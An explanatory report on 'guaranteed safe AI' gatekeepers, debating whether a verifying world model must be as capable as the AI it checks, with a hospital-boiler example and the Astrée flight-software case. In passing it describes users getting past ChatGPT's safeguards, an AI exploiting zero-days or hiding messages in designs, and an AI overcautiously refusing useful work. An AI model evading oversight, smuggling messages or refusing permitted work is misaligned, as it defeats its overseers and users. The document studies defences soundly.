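# Must a world model be as capable as the AI it checks?

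## World models, safety specifications and verifiers

In AI safety research, a gatekeeper checks an AI system's outputs and lets only verified ones reach the world. To pass, an output needs a proof that it meets a written safety requirement, or at least a proven limit on the probability that it does not. Such a proof depends on a description of the world in which the output will take effect. Researchers disagree about how well that description must predict the world. If it must predict as well as the AI does, the safeguard is about as hard to build as the AI itself.

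The idea is attractive because the usual alternative, testing, is weak. A tester can ask a system only finitely many questions, and good answers to those do not show how it will respond to the next one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, but whose precautions users got round within a day.

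David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published a first draft of the proposal on LessWrong in December 2022, titled *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The forum's index page *Open Agency Architecture* credits Eric Drexler alongside him. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained the plan to outsiders in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*. AI systems just short of human-level generality would help people build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would train a further AI inside it, and a formal proof would show that this AI avoids catastrophe there. Kolly and Segerie compared the simulation to a cross between Google Earth and two video games, and reported that Dalrymple believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

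Others were working along similar lines. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for machines with proofs of safety that reach down to the hardware, and Yoshua Bengio was developing a way for neural networks to infer explicit theories of the world from data. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety, Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell discovered how much their plans overlapped, and the joint paper followed in May 2024. By then Dalrymple was a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research programme for the agency around the gatekeeper. ARIA has since shifted the programme towards general tools for formal verification, as Ammann explained in the thesis's second version in May 2026.

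### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

Some safety rules need no description of the world. For example, a program can check the rule "never print this string" by comparing the output with the forbidden string, and the result doesn't depend on who reads the output or what they do with it. Rules of this kind can be demanding. Dalrymple mentions adversarial robustness, which concerns only inputs and outputs and roughly requires that small malicious changes to an input not change the answer.

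A checker can't apply the rule "never cause injury" by examining an AI's output alone. The command "open the valve" can scald somebody in one building and warm a radiator in another, and the wording of the command doesn't show which will happen. The checker also needs a way to predict the output's effects. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, it is possible to verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about the relation between inputs and outcomes.

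The first sort of rule often depends on an earlier judgement of the second sort. A ban on a string is useful only if the string is dangerous, and whoever wrote the ban had to work that out from some model of the world, even if only a mental one.

### One proposed action, step by step

Suppose an AI system controls a hospital's hot water and proposes to run the boiler on high for ten minutes. The gatekeeper needs three components to check the proposal.

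The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI gave a certain output. Here it might contain two facts: the water in the tank is now between 41 and 43 degrees, and on the high setting it warms by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees a minute, faster when the patients draw less of it.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in terms of the world model. Here it requires that the tank's temperature never exceed 50 degrees. That temperature is a *safety-relevant variable*, a quantity that the specification refers to.

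The *verifier* is the procedure that shows that the output meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. It uses the hottest starting point and the fastest warming to calculate a temperature of 43 + 10 × 0.5 = 48 degrees after ten minutes. The proposal passes, and the command goes to the boiler. If the AI had proposed fifteen minutes, the result would have been 50.5 degrees, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the command. The check doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal, so the AI itself can remain opaque.

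Real specifications will be harder to write. Dalrymple gives a sample that comes closer to the rule against injury. For each possible course of events, the world model yields two predictions, one with the AI in control and one with a controller that does nothing. The specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) that a person is harmed in the first case who would not have been harmed in the second. Somebody still has to define "harmed" inside the model, and the model has to cover what happens when the AI stays idle as well as when it acts.

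The verifier, by contrast, does not need to be very capable. Dalrymple wants powerful AI systems to search for proofs and a simple, trusted program to check them. Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of code are enough for the checking. Such a program needs no knowledge of boilers or patients. All of the gatekeeper's knowledge of the world is in the world model and the specification, so the argument about capability is about the world model.

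Dalrymple and colleagues also give the scheme in symbols. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the set of actions open to the AI, and O the set of observations it may receive. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions from its past observations and actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the AI passes if the result falls within a permissible range. In this version the verifier examines the whole policy before anyone deploys it. It can also examine outputs one at a time, as in the hospital.

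### Probability, nondeterminism and soundness

The function m returns a *set* of distributions, and much of the proposal depends on this. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it has several, the model is nondeterministic. It assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, and a guarantee must hold for every one of them. Dalrymple uses the older names Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty for the two cases and wants a modelling language that can express both.

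The hospital model can use both probability and nondeterminism. If a valve has a long service record, engineers know how often such valves stick, and the verifier can use that probability. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for forty patients deciding to shower at once, so the model treats their water use as nondeterministic. It allows every draw from nothing up to the most the pipes can carry, and the verifier assumes the worst case, which here is that nobody draws any water. The guarantee can then be that, whatever the patients do, the probability that the tank passes 50 degrees is below one in ten thousand.

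A model can be vague in this way and still be reliable. For example, a model might claim only that the water temperature stays below 50 degrees, which fits 20 degrees as well as 49. If the water never reaches 50, the claim is true and a verifier can rely on it. A model that forecasts 46.3 degrees is far more exact, but if the water then reaches 51, someone who relied on the forecast gets scalded. A model or a check is *sound* if it never leads to an unsafe output being called safe, so a sound model can be vague but can't err in the dangerous direction.

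The standard way to get soundness is *overapproximation*, in which the model includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If every course of events in the model is acceptable, the real one is too, because the model includes it. But the extra possibilities can make the check block safe outputs. When the gatekeeper refused the fifteen-minute run, the tank may really have been at 42 degrees with a warming rate of 0.3 degrees a minute. The run would then have ended at a harmless 46.5 degrees, and a sound check would have blocked a good proposal. A check is *useful* if it passes a large share of the outputs that are both safe and worth having. The more possibilities the model includes, the more of those outputs the check will block.

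Engineers knew about this trade-off well before the gatekeeper proposal. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Overapproximate models of the environment usually work well enough for device drivers, or for the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expected such models to produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. They also doubted that anyone could even list all the variables that matter.

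The model may also be wrong, in which case a proof based on it establishes nothing about the actual boiler. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand, so even a small ε matters over a long run. They suggest two remedies. One is a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with events during operation and switches to a safe mode when they differ. The other is to let the AI's permission lapse after a fixed period unless the verifier renews it.

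### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank different ways of creating a world model on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | What serves as the world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the design of the AI | A chatbot that its developer trains, tests and releases |
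| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next seconds of street video from a car's steering |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to known scientific models | Bengio's plan for a network that samples theories according to their probability given the data |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | An epidemic simulator that a language model wrote and epidemiologists checked |
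| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, with fluids built up from molecules and molecules from atoms |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a program never prints a certain string |

Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, both lack a world model. At level 0, this is because nobody has written the assumptions down. The output rules discussed earlier belong at level 5, where there are no assumptions to write down.

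The scale ranks world models by the grounds people have for trusting them, not by their predictive power, meaning how finely and accurately they distinguish the consequences of different outputs. A level 1 simulator might well forecast what happens on a street better than any model an expert could audit, but it ranks near the bottom because nobody can say where it will fail. One gatekeeper may also mix levels, for example by using strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people nearby.

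### How complete the model has to be

None of the levels requires modelling everything. Dalrymple and colleagues state that "the world model need not be a 'complete' model of the world", and that the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Under their definition, the model must cover the future effects that are relevant to the specification. It need not predict other things, and even its relevant predictions need not be precise. Kolly and Segerie report an example from Dalrymple of how little may be enough: a listener who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

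Some of what Dalrymple and his colleagues write also supports the view that a world model must be as capable as the AI it checks. Dalrymple introduces the gatekeeper as an AI that must "fully understand" the real-world consequences of another AI's actions, though a few pages later he asks only for a model of the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guaranteeing a chatbot won't give harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything. They add that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI, and propose nondeterminism as a way to avoid needing one.

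In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) list world models with formal guarantees as a direction worth pursuing, but acknowledge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. They also cite a more general reason for doubt from cybernetics, Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that for guarantees to be possible, a controller must generally be at least as complex as what it controls. Yet a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without matching the complexity of the house, so how strictly the law limits a controller depends on which kind of complexity is measured.

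Critics of the gatekeeper argue that a world model must predict the world about as well as the AI it checks, a condition this report calls capability parity. Otherwise, they say, it cannot separate harmful outputs from harmless ones without blocking nearly everything. Defenders argue that a well-chosen specification mentions few quantities, so a partial model, which covers only what is needed to predict them, can be sound and useful even if it falls far short of the AI in everything else.

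## The argument that the checking model must match the AI

The critics' case is easiest to follow in a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, in the comments on a post announcing the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied there to a critic who was very probably Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The critic mentions having already written about Bengio's plan, and other commenters on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a post that reprints the plan, attribute the same objection to "Ryan".

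The critic took the plan to be that people would build by hand a readable world model "as smart as our AI", and he expected this to fail even with vast amounts of AI labour. He still thought the idea reasonable to explore as a long shot, and he warned that he might have some details wrong. Skalse replied that he did: nobody has to build the model by hand, and it need not predict as well as the AI. The critic then explained why he thought it would have to. His reasons, scattered over several comments, amount to an argument with four premises:

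1. A world model is worth its cost only where existing tools cannot already check the AI's output.
2. In those cases, the world model has to predict what the output does to the safety-relevant variables.
3. An output can affect those variables through any number of intermediate steps, so predicting them is about as hard as predicting the world.
4. A model that predicts much worse than the AI cannot judge outputs that depend on things only the AI knows.

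On this view, the world model must therefore predict about as well as the AI or have what the critic calls a "wildly different capability profile". A model with such a profile could be far weaker than the AI at most things and very strong at a few. Skalse believes such models are possible.

### Checks that engineers can already make

Skalse began his defence with examples from other fields. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, given certain assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within fixed limits on time and memory without predicting all its inputs. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate. He thought a fairly simple world model might likewise be enough to prove that an AI will never copy itself to an outside computer,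 or never tamper with a particular sensor.

The critic accepted the examples but thought they missed the point. People can already check code and bridges, so a gatekeeper that checks only those adds little. He wanted to know whether a purpose-built world model could check interesting outputs that no present tool can. He could think of only one way such a model might succeed, which was by predicting the world in general as well as the AI does.

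The existing tools already rely on world models, though it is fair to ask what a gatekeeper would add to them. The proof about the bridge depends on a model of loads, steel and shaking ground, and the proof about the protocol depends on assumptions about what an attacker can compute. Both models are partial but already useful, so they are directly relevant to how far the method can go.

People also leave many things unchecked because checking takes so much work, even when they know enough to do it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that proving even fairly simple properties of software takes a great deal of specialist labour, which they hope AI systems will take over. They think some goals need no complex world model, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A gatekeeper that made such proofs easy to produce could be worth building even if it predicted nothing that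 engineers can't predict today.

Skalse's examples give weaker support to his larger hope that leaving out most of the world, which works on a small scale, will also work on a medium or large one. One reason it might not is that engineers design bridges and protocols partly to be easy to analyse, while nobody designed the economy that way.

### Predicting one thing that may depend on everything

Both sides accept that the world model must predict an output's effects on the safety-relevant variables. Skalse adds that it only needs to do this for reachable outputs, meaning those the AI can produce. The critic replied that predicting only a few variables saves little work, because the path from an output to a variable can involve anything.

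Suppose the AI in the hospital also writes the notices on the wards, while the safety specification still covers only the temperature of the hot water. A notice about a heatwave, a burst main or a football match on television could change how many patients shower that evening, and so the tank's temperature. To forecast that temperature to the nearest degree, a model would have to know a lot about how patients respond to notices.

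The critic made the same point with a thought experiment about text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The critic imagined someone having to build a readable predictor that matches the AI only on scientific papers with the capital letters removed. The critic thought this predictor would be just as hard to build as one for all text, because the hard part remains: to predict the next word of a physics paper, the model still has to follow the physics.

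He is right that a short list of variables can depend on a great deal. But the comparison also assumes that the gatekeeper needs the same sort of prediction as a language model, which has to put a sensible probability on every possible next word. Checking a safety specification often requires predicting only whether some quantity will stay within a limit, which can be much easier. For example, someone who knows no science can predict with near certainty that the next word of a physics paper will have fewer than forty letters. The hospital's model can ignore the notices for a similar reason. It already assumes the worst case, in which nobody draws any water, and no notice can reduce water use below zero.

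Skalse made a related point when the critic asked how an AI that guarded against a million rival theories would ever do anything. He said that if you picked a building at random anywhere on earth, you would give any particular floor plan a probability below one in a million, yet you could be almost sure that the building has a door and a roof. Similarly, the rival theories may agree on the one thing that matters. He also said that one can be confident the stock market will grow on average without knowing its course. That example is less reassuring for safety, because growth on average doesn't limit the losses in a bad year.

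A crude substitute can sometimes also replace a complicated intermediate step. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's co-authors, describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. The example supports the claim that rough models can be good enough for performance. A proof of safety would also need a limit on the error, and nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from the real contact.

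The critic's third premise therefore holds only for some specifications. It fails for the water temperature because a physical limit makes most of the intermediate steps irrelevant. If the specification instead required that no patient ever come to harm, a notice could violate it in countless ways, such as by giving the wrong dose of a drug or sending people to the wrong exit, and the size of the pipes would not rule these out.

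### Things that only the AI knows

The critic illustrates his fourth premise with computer code that contains a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. A world model that can't tell such code from safe code would have to block all code, and he thought telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

How much this matters depends on what the AI knows that the model doesn't. If the AI has discovered a consequence of facts the model already contains, a large gap in ability need not cause harm, because the AI can hand over its proof and a simple program can check each line. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise.

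The AI may instead have information that the world model lacks, and no proof can make up for that. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. If the AI has learned those facts from data and the world model doesn't include them, the verifier can't derive them, however long it runs.

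The result may be a blocked output or an accident. Suppose the hospital's AI has learned that the burner control jams after eight minutes on the high setting, so the water keeps heating after the ten minutes are up. If the world model's builders allowed for a jam, the gatekeeper will block the command, even on days when the control works and the AI has detected this. If they never thought of a jam, the gatekeeper will calculate 48 degrees as before and let through a command that scalds somebody.

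Allowing for ignorance can also make an AI too cautious. One objection in the discussion of *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* concerns an AI that holds back whenever any theory it takes seriously predicts harm. One such theory is that harm follows whenever people don't understand what is going on. An AI that can't rule this theory out will do nothing that depends on its superior knowledge, which was the reason for using it.

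Defenders can respond by limiting which answers the AI can give. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring the AI to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. A malicious AI could not pick the one design with a hidden message in it from a thousand correct designs. However, the world model would still have to be right about the effects of the AI's answer, and many tasks have no single right answer. A commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this condition.

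### A readable GPT-3

Most discussions of world models mix up the difficulty of making the model predict well with the difficulty of making it understandable to people. The critic separated them by imagining a world model exactly as smart as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but with workings that people could magically read. He thought this model would be useless because it would be too weak to judge a stronger AI's outputs, and anyone who wanted GPT-3's abilities could just train GPT-3 and leave it unreadable. So a useful world model has to be smarter than GPT-3 or have very different strengths. He could not imagine a plausible one that greatly extended what people can check without having to be smart.

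Skalse agreed that a readable GPT-3 would do little for safety proofs, but for a different reason. He said that GPT-3's capabilities are "wide but shallow", while safety proofs mostly need capabilities that are "narrow but deep". He still thought researchers could learn a great deal from a readable GPT-3 about how to implement cognitive algorithms.

GPT-3 can write passable paragraphs about boilers, sonnets and tax law, but nobody could use it to prove a limit on the temperature of the hospital's tank. The hospital's world model contains two facts, and the limit follows directly from them. Skalse's more ambitious example is a detailed model of the human body, which might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow even if it left out a lot of the knowledge of the AI that designed the chemical.

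The thought experiment counts against a mediocre model of everything, but not against a narrow, deep model. The phrase "as smart as GPT-3" suggests a single scale of ability, and the model of the boiler has no obvious place on it. The critic's conclusion allows for a model with an unusual profile of abilities, so he and Skalse disagree about whether anyone can build one for outputs that existing tools can't check. Neither has much evidence. The critic reports that he can't picture such a model, and Skalse's model of the body doesn't exist yet.

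### Three meanings of "as capable"

The two sides also mean different things when they ask whether a world model must be as capable as the AI.

On the broadest reading, the model has to predict everything as well as the AI does. The critic's opening comment suggests this, and Skalse rejects it. Taken literally, this is more than the critic needs, since the hospital's model doesn't have to match the AI's knowledge of medieval history. Later in the thread, the critic gives a narrower condition. He says the problem would be solved if people could read off the variables they cared about, define harm in terms of them, and rely on the model to be competitive with the AI at predicting them.

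On this narrower reading, the model has to match the AI only on the safety-relevant variables and only over the reachable outputs. The critic accepts the restriction but thinks it makes the task hardly any easier, because those variables may depend on anything. Skalse has a similar requirement, that the model be "good at predicting" those variables over that range, but a model can meet it without predicting them as well as the AI does. In the hospital, the AI might accurately predict that a ten-minute run will end at 44.6 degrees, while the world model can establish only that it will end no higher than 48. The AI is better at predicting the quantity in the specification, but the gatekeeper can still safely pass the command. The model needs to match the AI more closely only if the useful proposals lie near the limit, for example if the hospital needs water at 49.5 degrees.

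On a third reading, only ambitious specifications require a model as capable as the AI. Skalse comes close to accepting this when he writes that for some complex safety properties the world model will probably "have to be very smart". He says elsewhere that the more useful specifications would need a model of the physics of the AI's surroundings and perhaps of human behaviour, though he would rather avoid modelling human behaviour. He expects such a model to be hard to build, but no harder than other problems in alignment research, such as working out how a neural network computes its answers.

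The breadth of the specification also matters in the earlier objection to Bengio's plan, which compares two tasks. The first is a well-known puzzle about guarding a diamond in a vault, where the bad outcome happens soon if it happens at all. The second is ruling out every bad outcome, including those that take a very long time to appear. The second task is far harder and closer to what people want from a safeguard on a powerful general-purpose AI.

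The disagreement is therefore largely about whether modest specifications are enough to make a powerful AI both safe and worth running. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent critic of the approach, complained in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that its advocates use closed, well-understood settings to show that guarantees are feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI to show that they are important. He admitted that different advocates often make these two arguments. His complaint is fair against anyone who treats a proof about a bridge as evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can be made safe.

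This argument has less force against a defender who names a modest but very valuable task, as Dalrymple has tried to do. Writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he predicts that if his plan fails, the most likely result is an AI that does nothing, but he thinks some valuable tasks can avoid this. He suggests building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly altering existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. The script removes most outputs that would require a model of human psychology. Dalrymple concedes that such tasks may not be enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, when somebody might still build a catastrophically dangerous AI.

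### Dangerous plans as evidence that the world is predictable

Some people object that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that devises complicated plans and reliably carries them out, which it could hardly do without predicting the world well. They conclude that if AI systems can become dangerous in this way, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

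This is a reasonable answer to the objection about chaos. Someone who fears that an AI will steer events toward its own ends can't easily claim that nothing could predict where events lead. But the answer covers only deliberate harm. An AI might also cause an accident it did not foresee, and its skill at planning is no evidence that another model would have foreseen it.

A planner may also need less foresight than a gatekeeper. A driver can reliably cross a city without predicting the traffic, because she can correct her course as she goes and keep to roads she knows. A gatekeeper has to either judge whatever route the AI proposes or refuse it.

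As a reply to the critic, the argument is much weaker. It gives us reason to believe in only one accurate model, the one inside the dangerous AI. That model matches the AI's predictive power trivially, since it is the AI's own model, and people can neither read it nor trust it. The critic could accept the whole argument and still conclude that an adequate world model has to be as capable as the AI. Defenders must also argue that a simpler model can foresee the harm in a cleverer planner's plans. Their favourite supporting example is chess, where the rules are far simpler than skilled play.

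Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They say that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. That may be true of guarantees, but other safeguards, such as watching an untrusted AI closely and limiting its access, aim only to make harm less likely, and weaker assumptions may be enough.

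### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can reliably decide whether an AI will do harm. They base this on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

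A perfect harm-checker would always report correctly whether a program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A gatekeeper has an easier task, because it may refuse anything it can't prove safe. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and release a poison if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so a gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the program is dangerous, but it can refuse to run it and nobody loses anything of value. As Skalse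 points out, programmers prove that particular programs halt, even though no method works for all programs.

A gatekeeper that refused every output would be sound and very easy to program. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how many useful outputs a sound gatekeeper could pass, which is what the critic and Skalse disagree about. It also gives no reason to prefer a more capable world model, because the same limit would apply to a model that matched or far surpassed the AI.

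The critic's doubt about proof is practical. If the world model is a detailed simulation, running it on many inputs may take too much computation, and he is very sceptical that anyone could prove anything about its predictions. A model with enough predictive power to meet his demand might therefore be too complicated to use in a proof. Skalse expects the proofs to be difficult but not necessarily unworkable, because engineers already verify other software in complex settings and AI systems could make the work much easier.

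## Soundness, usefulness and the need to predict

A gatekeeper that refuses every output is sound, so a gatekeeper needs predictive power only if it also has to let good outputs through. How capable the world model must be therefore depends on how many good outputs people want passed and how hard those are to distinguish from dangerous ones.

### The acceptance rule

Let a be an action that the AI proposes, and p(a) the true probability that it causes harm, as the safety specification defines harm. From the world model, the verifier derives u(a), an upper bound on that probability. If the model is nondeterministic, u(a) is the highest probability of harm under any of the distributions the model allows. People choose a threshold t, such as one in ten thousand, and the gatekeeper accepts the action if

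u(a) ≤ t.

The check is sound if u(a) ≥ p(a) for every action the AI can produce. Every accepted action then satisfies p(a) ≤ u(a) ≤ t, so its true risk is no higher than the threshold. A model that sets u(a) = 1 for every action meets the soundness condition, since no probability exceeds 1, but it blocks every action if the threshold is below 1.

Usefulness needs a separate measure. Let G be the set of actions that are both safe, meaning p(a) ≤ t, and worth having. Then

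usefulness = (number of actions in G with u(a) ≤ t) ÷ (number of actions in G).

The model with u(a) = 1 everywhere scores zero. To score higher, a model has to give some actions a bound below 1, and each such bound is a claim about the world that could be false.

The model must give the same bound to all actions it cannot distinguish. The hospital's model, for example, cannot distinguish a command given on a day when the burner control works from the same command on a day when the control jams. If the check is sound, the bound for a group of actions the model cannot distinguish is at least as high as the greatest true risk among them, so a single unsafe action blocks every safe one in the group. The usefulness of a sound gatekeeper therefore cannot exceed the share of G that the model can distinguish from every unsafe action.

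The argument only requires the world model to bound risk well enough to decide which actions to allow. The AI may be able to distinguish an action with a one-in-a-million risk from one with a one-in-a-billion risk. But if the threshold is one in ten thousand, a world model that gives both a bound of one in twenty thousand leads to the same decisions. The model also doesn't have to predict what unsafe actions would do, as long as it never classifies one as safe.

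### Ten thousand code changes

Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 changes to the hospital's software. Twenty of them introduce a zero-day that no one else knows about, and each would lead to harm. The other 9,980 are safe and worth having. The table compares three invented world models.

| World model | Safe changes passed | Harmful changes passed | Sound? | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: cannot tell the changes apart | 0 of 9,980 | 0 of 20 | Yes | 0% |
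| Strict: clears only what it can show to be harmless | 9,481 of 9,980 | 0 of 20 | Yes | 95% |
| Lenient: blocks only what resembles a known kind of flaw | 9,970 of 9,980 | 2 of 20 | No | 99.9% |

The builders of the blind model might know that about 20 changes in 10,000 are harmful and so give every change a risk of 0.2%. That figure is right on average, but it isn't an upper bound for each change, because a change that contains the flaw will do harm. With a threshold of 1%, the gatekeeper would pass all 20 harmful changes, and an AI that knew which ones they were could propose only those.

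Overall accuracy, the usual score for predictions, is a poor guide here because it counts blocking a safe change and passing a zero-day as equal mistakes. The lenient model is the most accurate of the three, classifying 9,988 changes correctly against 9,501 for the strict model. But a gatekeeper that passed every change would also beat the strict model, with 9,980 correct, while letting in every flaw.

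The strict model could be crude. It might approve changes that only reword the text on a screen, and code written in a restricted style that lets a simple tool prove no memory error is possible. It would not need a list of zero-days. But it would also block 499 safe changes, which probably include the AI's most original code. If those changes carried half the value of the work, the gatekeeper would lose half the value while passing 95% of the changes. People could review the 519 blocked changes by hand, which is far less work than reviewing all 10,000, but only about 4% of the 519 would be harmful, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms get careless.

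### Whether caution can replace knowledge

In 2023, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem of zero-days in a comment on Kolly and Segerie's account of Dalrymple's plan. He considered a deliberately small guarantee, that a screen truthfully shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could use a zero-day to falsify the display. Roger asked whether the world model would have to contain every possible zero-day, or whether all the software and hardware would need proofs of correctness, which might cost a great deal. The only alternative he saw was a cautious model that quickly outputs "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI does something outside a few simple patterns.

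Another commenter replied that the plan was closer to this alternative. The gatekeeper would reject any action for which the model could not confidently rule out an attack. If it did so during training, the AI would learn to propose simpler actions that are easier to verify. This could make the system more useful without improving the model, because usefulness depends on what the AI proposes as well as on what the model can distinguish. The commenter acknowledged that people also want the AI to do important work.

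Roger inferred from the reply that a guarantee could be about the proposed action instead of the whole computer. Nobody would have to show that the software has no flaws, only that this action is extremely unlikely to trigger one. For example, if a program mishandles messages above a certain length, a gatekeeper that passes only short messages protects it, even if nobody has discovered the flaw. Roger thought such bounds would be easier to get, but guessed that no foreseeable formal method could provide them with few enough false alarms.

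The critic in the 2024 exchange with Skalse was more dismissive. He wrote that being conservative "doesn't seem to buy much", because the model would still have to distinguish zero-days from safe code. The argument about indistinguishable actions partly supports him, because caution raises u(a), and raising u(a) never gets a safe action accepted.

But caution does change which distinctions the model has to make. It can pick out some code that is certainly harmless and leave the rest unsorted, as the strict model does, rather than sort all code into flawed and flawless. Judging the hardest cases may take as much intelligence as the critic thought, but a gatekeeper can block those and still be useful if most of the valuable code is easy to recognise as safe.

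Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers worries about prediction by pointing out that a sound model need not be exact. In the terms used here, u(a) may be far above p(a). This explains how an inexact model can be safe, which the critic had not denied, but not how often u(a) would fall below the threshold for a useful action.

Hatfield-Dodds attacked the proposal on this point, calling it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be non-vacuous, that is, tight enough to rule anything out. He also thought that planning for a runtime monitor would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This second objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and the monitor is there to catch the model's mistakes. His claim about overapproximations is empirical, and engineers have been testing it on real programs for more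 than twenty years.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

Astrée is a static analyser, a program that examines other programs without running them. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started work on it in 2001. It tries to prove that a program written in C can never have a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the computer to store.

For each point in the program, Astrée calculates a range that includes every value a variable can have there, and possibly others. Suppose a line divides by X, and Astrée calculates that X lies between 0 and 10 just before it. Astrée raises an alarm because the range includes 0. If X can never actually be 0 at that point, the alarm is false. This overapproximation ensures that Astrée doesn't miss errors of the kinds it covers, but it also causes false alarms.

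Most analysers raise many false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the typical rate at 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) estimates that even a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to check by hand. If nobody could clear a gatekeeper's alarms, a single false one would block the whole program. If each of 1,000 operations had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the program would pass with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The real chance would be higher because alarms come in clusters, since one weakness in the analysis can cause hundreds of them. Even so, a check on a long output has to be far more precise than a check on a single command.

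Astrée reached that precision in November 2003, when it proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors. It analysed the program's 132,000 lines in an hour and twenty minutes and raised no false alarms. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée later analysed the A380's flight-control code in 14 hours, again without false alarms, and that it has produced such proofs for programs of over a million lines.

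Two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, describe the work behind such a result in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. They analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, and the first run gave 467 alarms. In a companion paper, *Astrée*, they trace many of these alarms to one routine that greatly widened the calculated ranges each time the program used it. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's makers added a setting that reduced the alarms to 327.

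Most of the remaining alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée had not connected the positions of the two entries, so it could not rule out that the entries were equal. The engineers made it consider each position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11. Some of these were genuine, including one about an integer too large for its type, which each compiler may handle in its own way under the C standard. The engineers eventually got rid of all the false alarms.

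Astrée's world model consists of the rules of C on a particular machine, the ranges of the hardware inputs and a limit on how long the program runs. It contains no aerodynamics, weather or pilots, and Astrée could not have designed a flight-control system. This case shows that a world model doesn't always have to be as capable as the system it checks, and that sound bounds aren't always vacuous.

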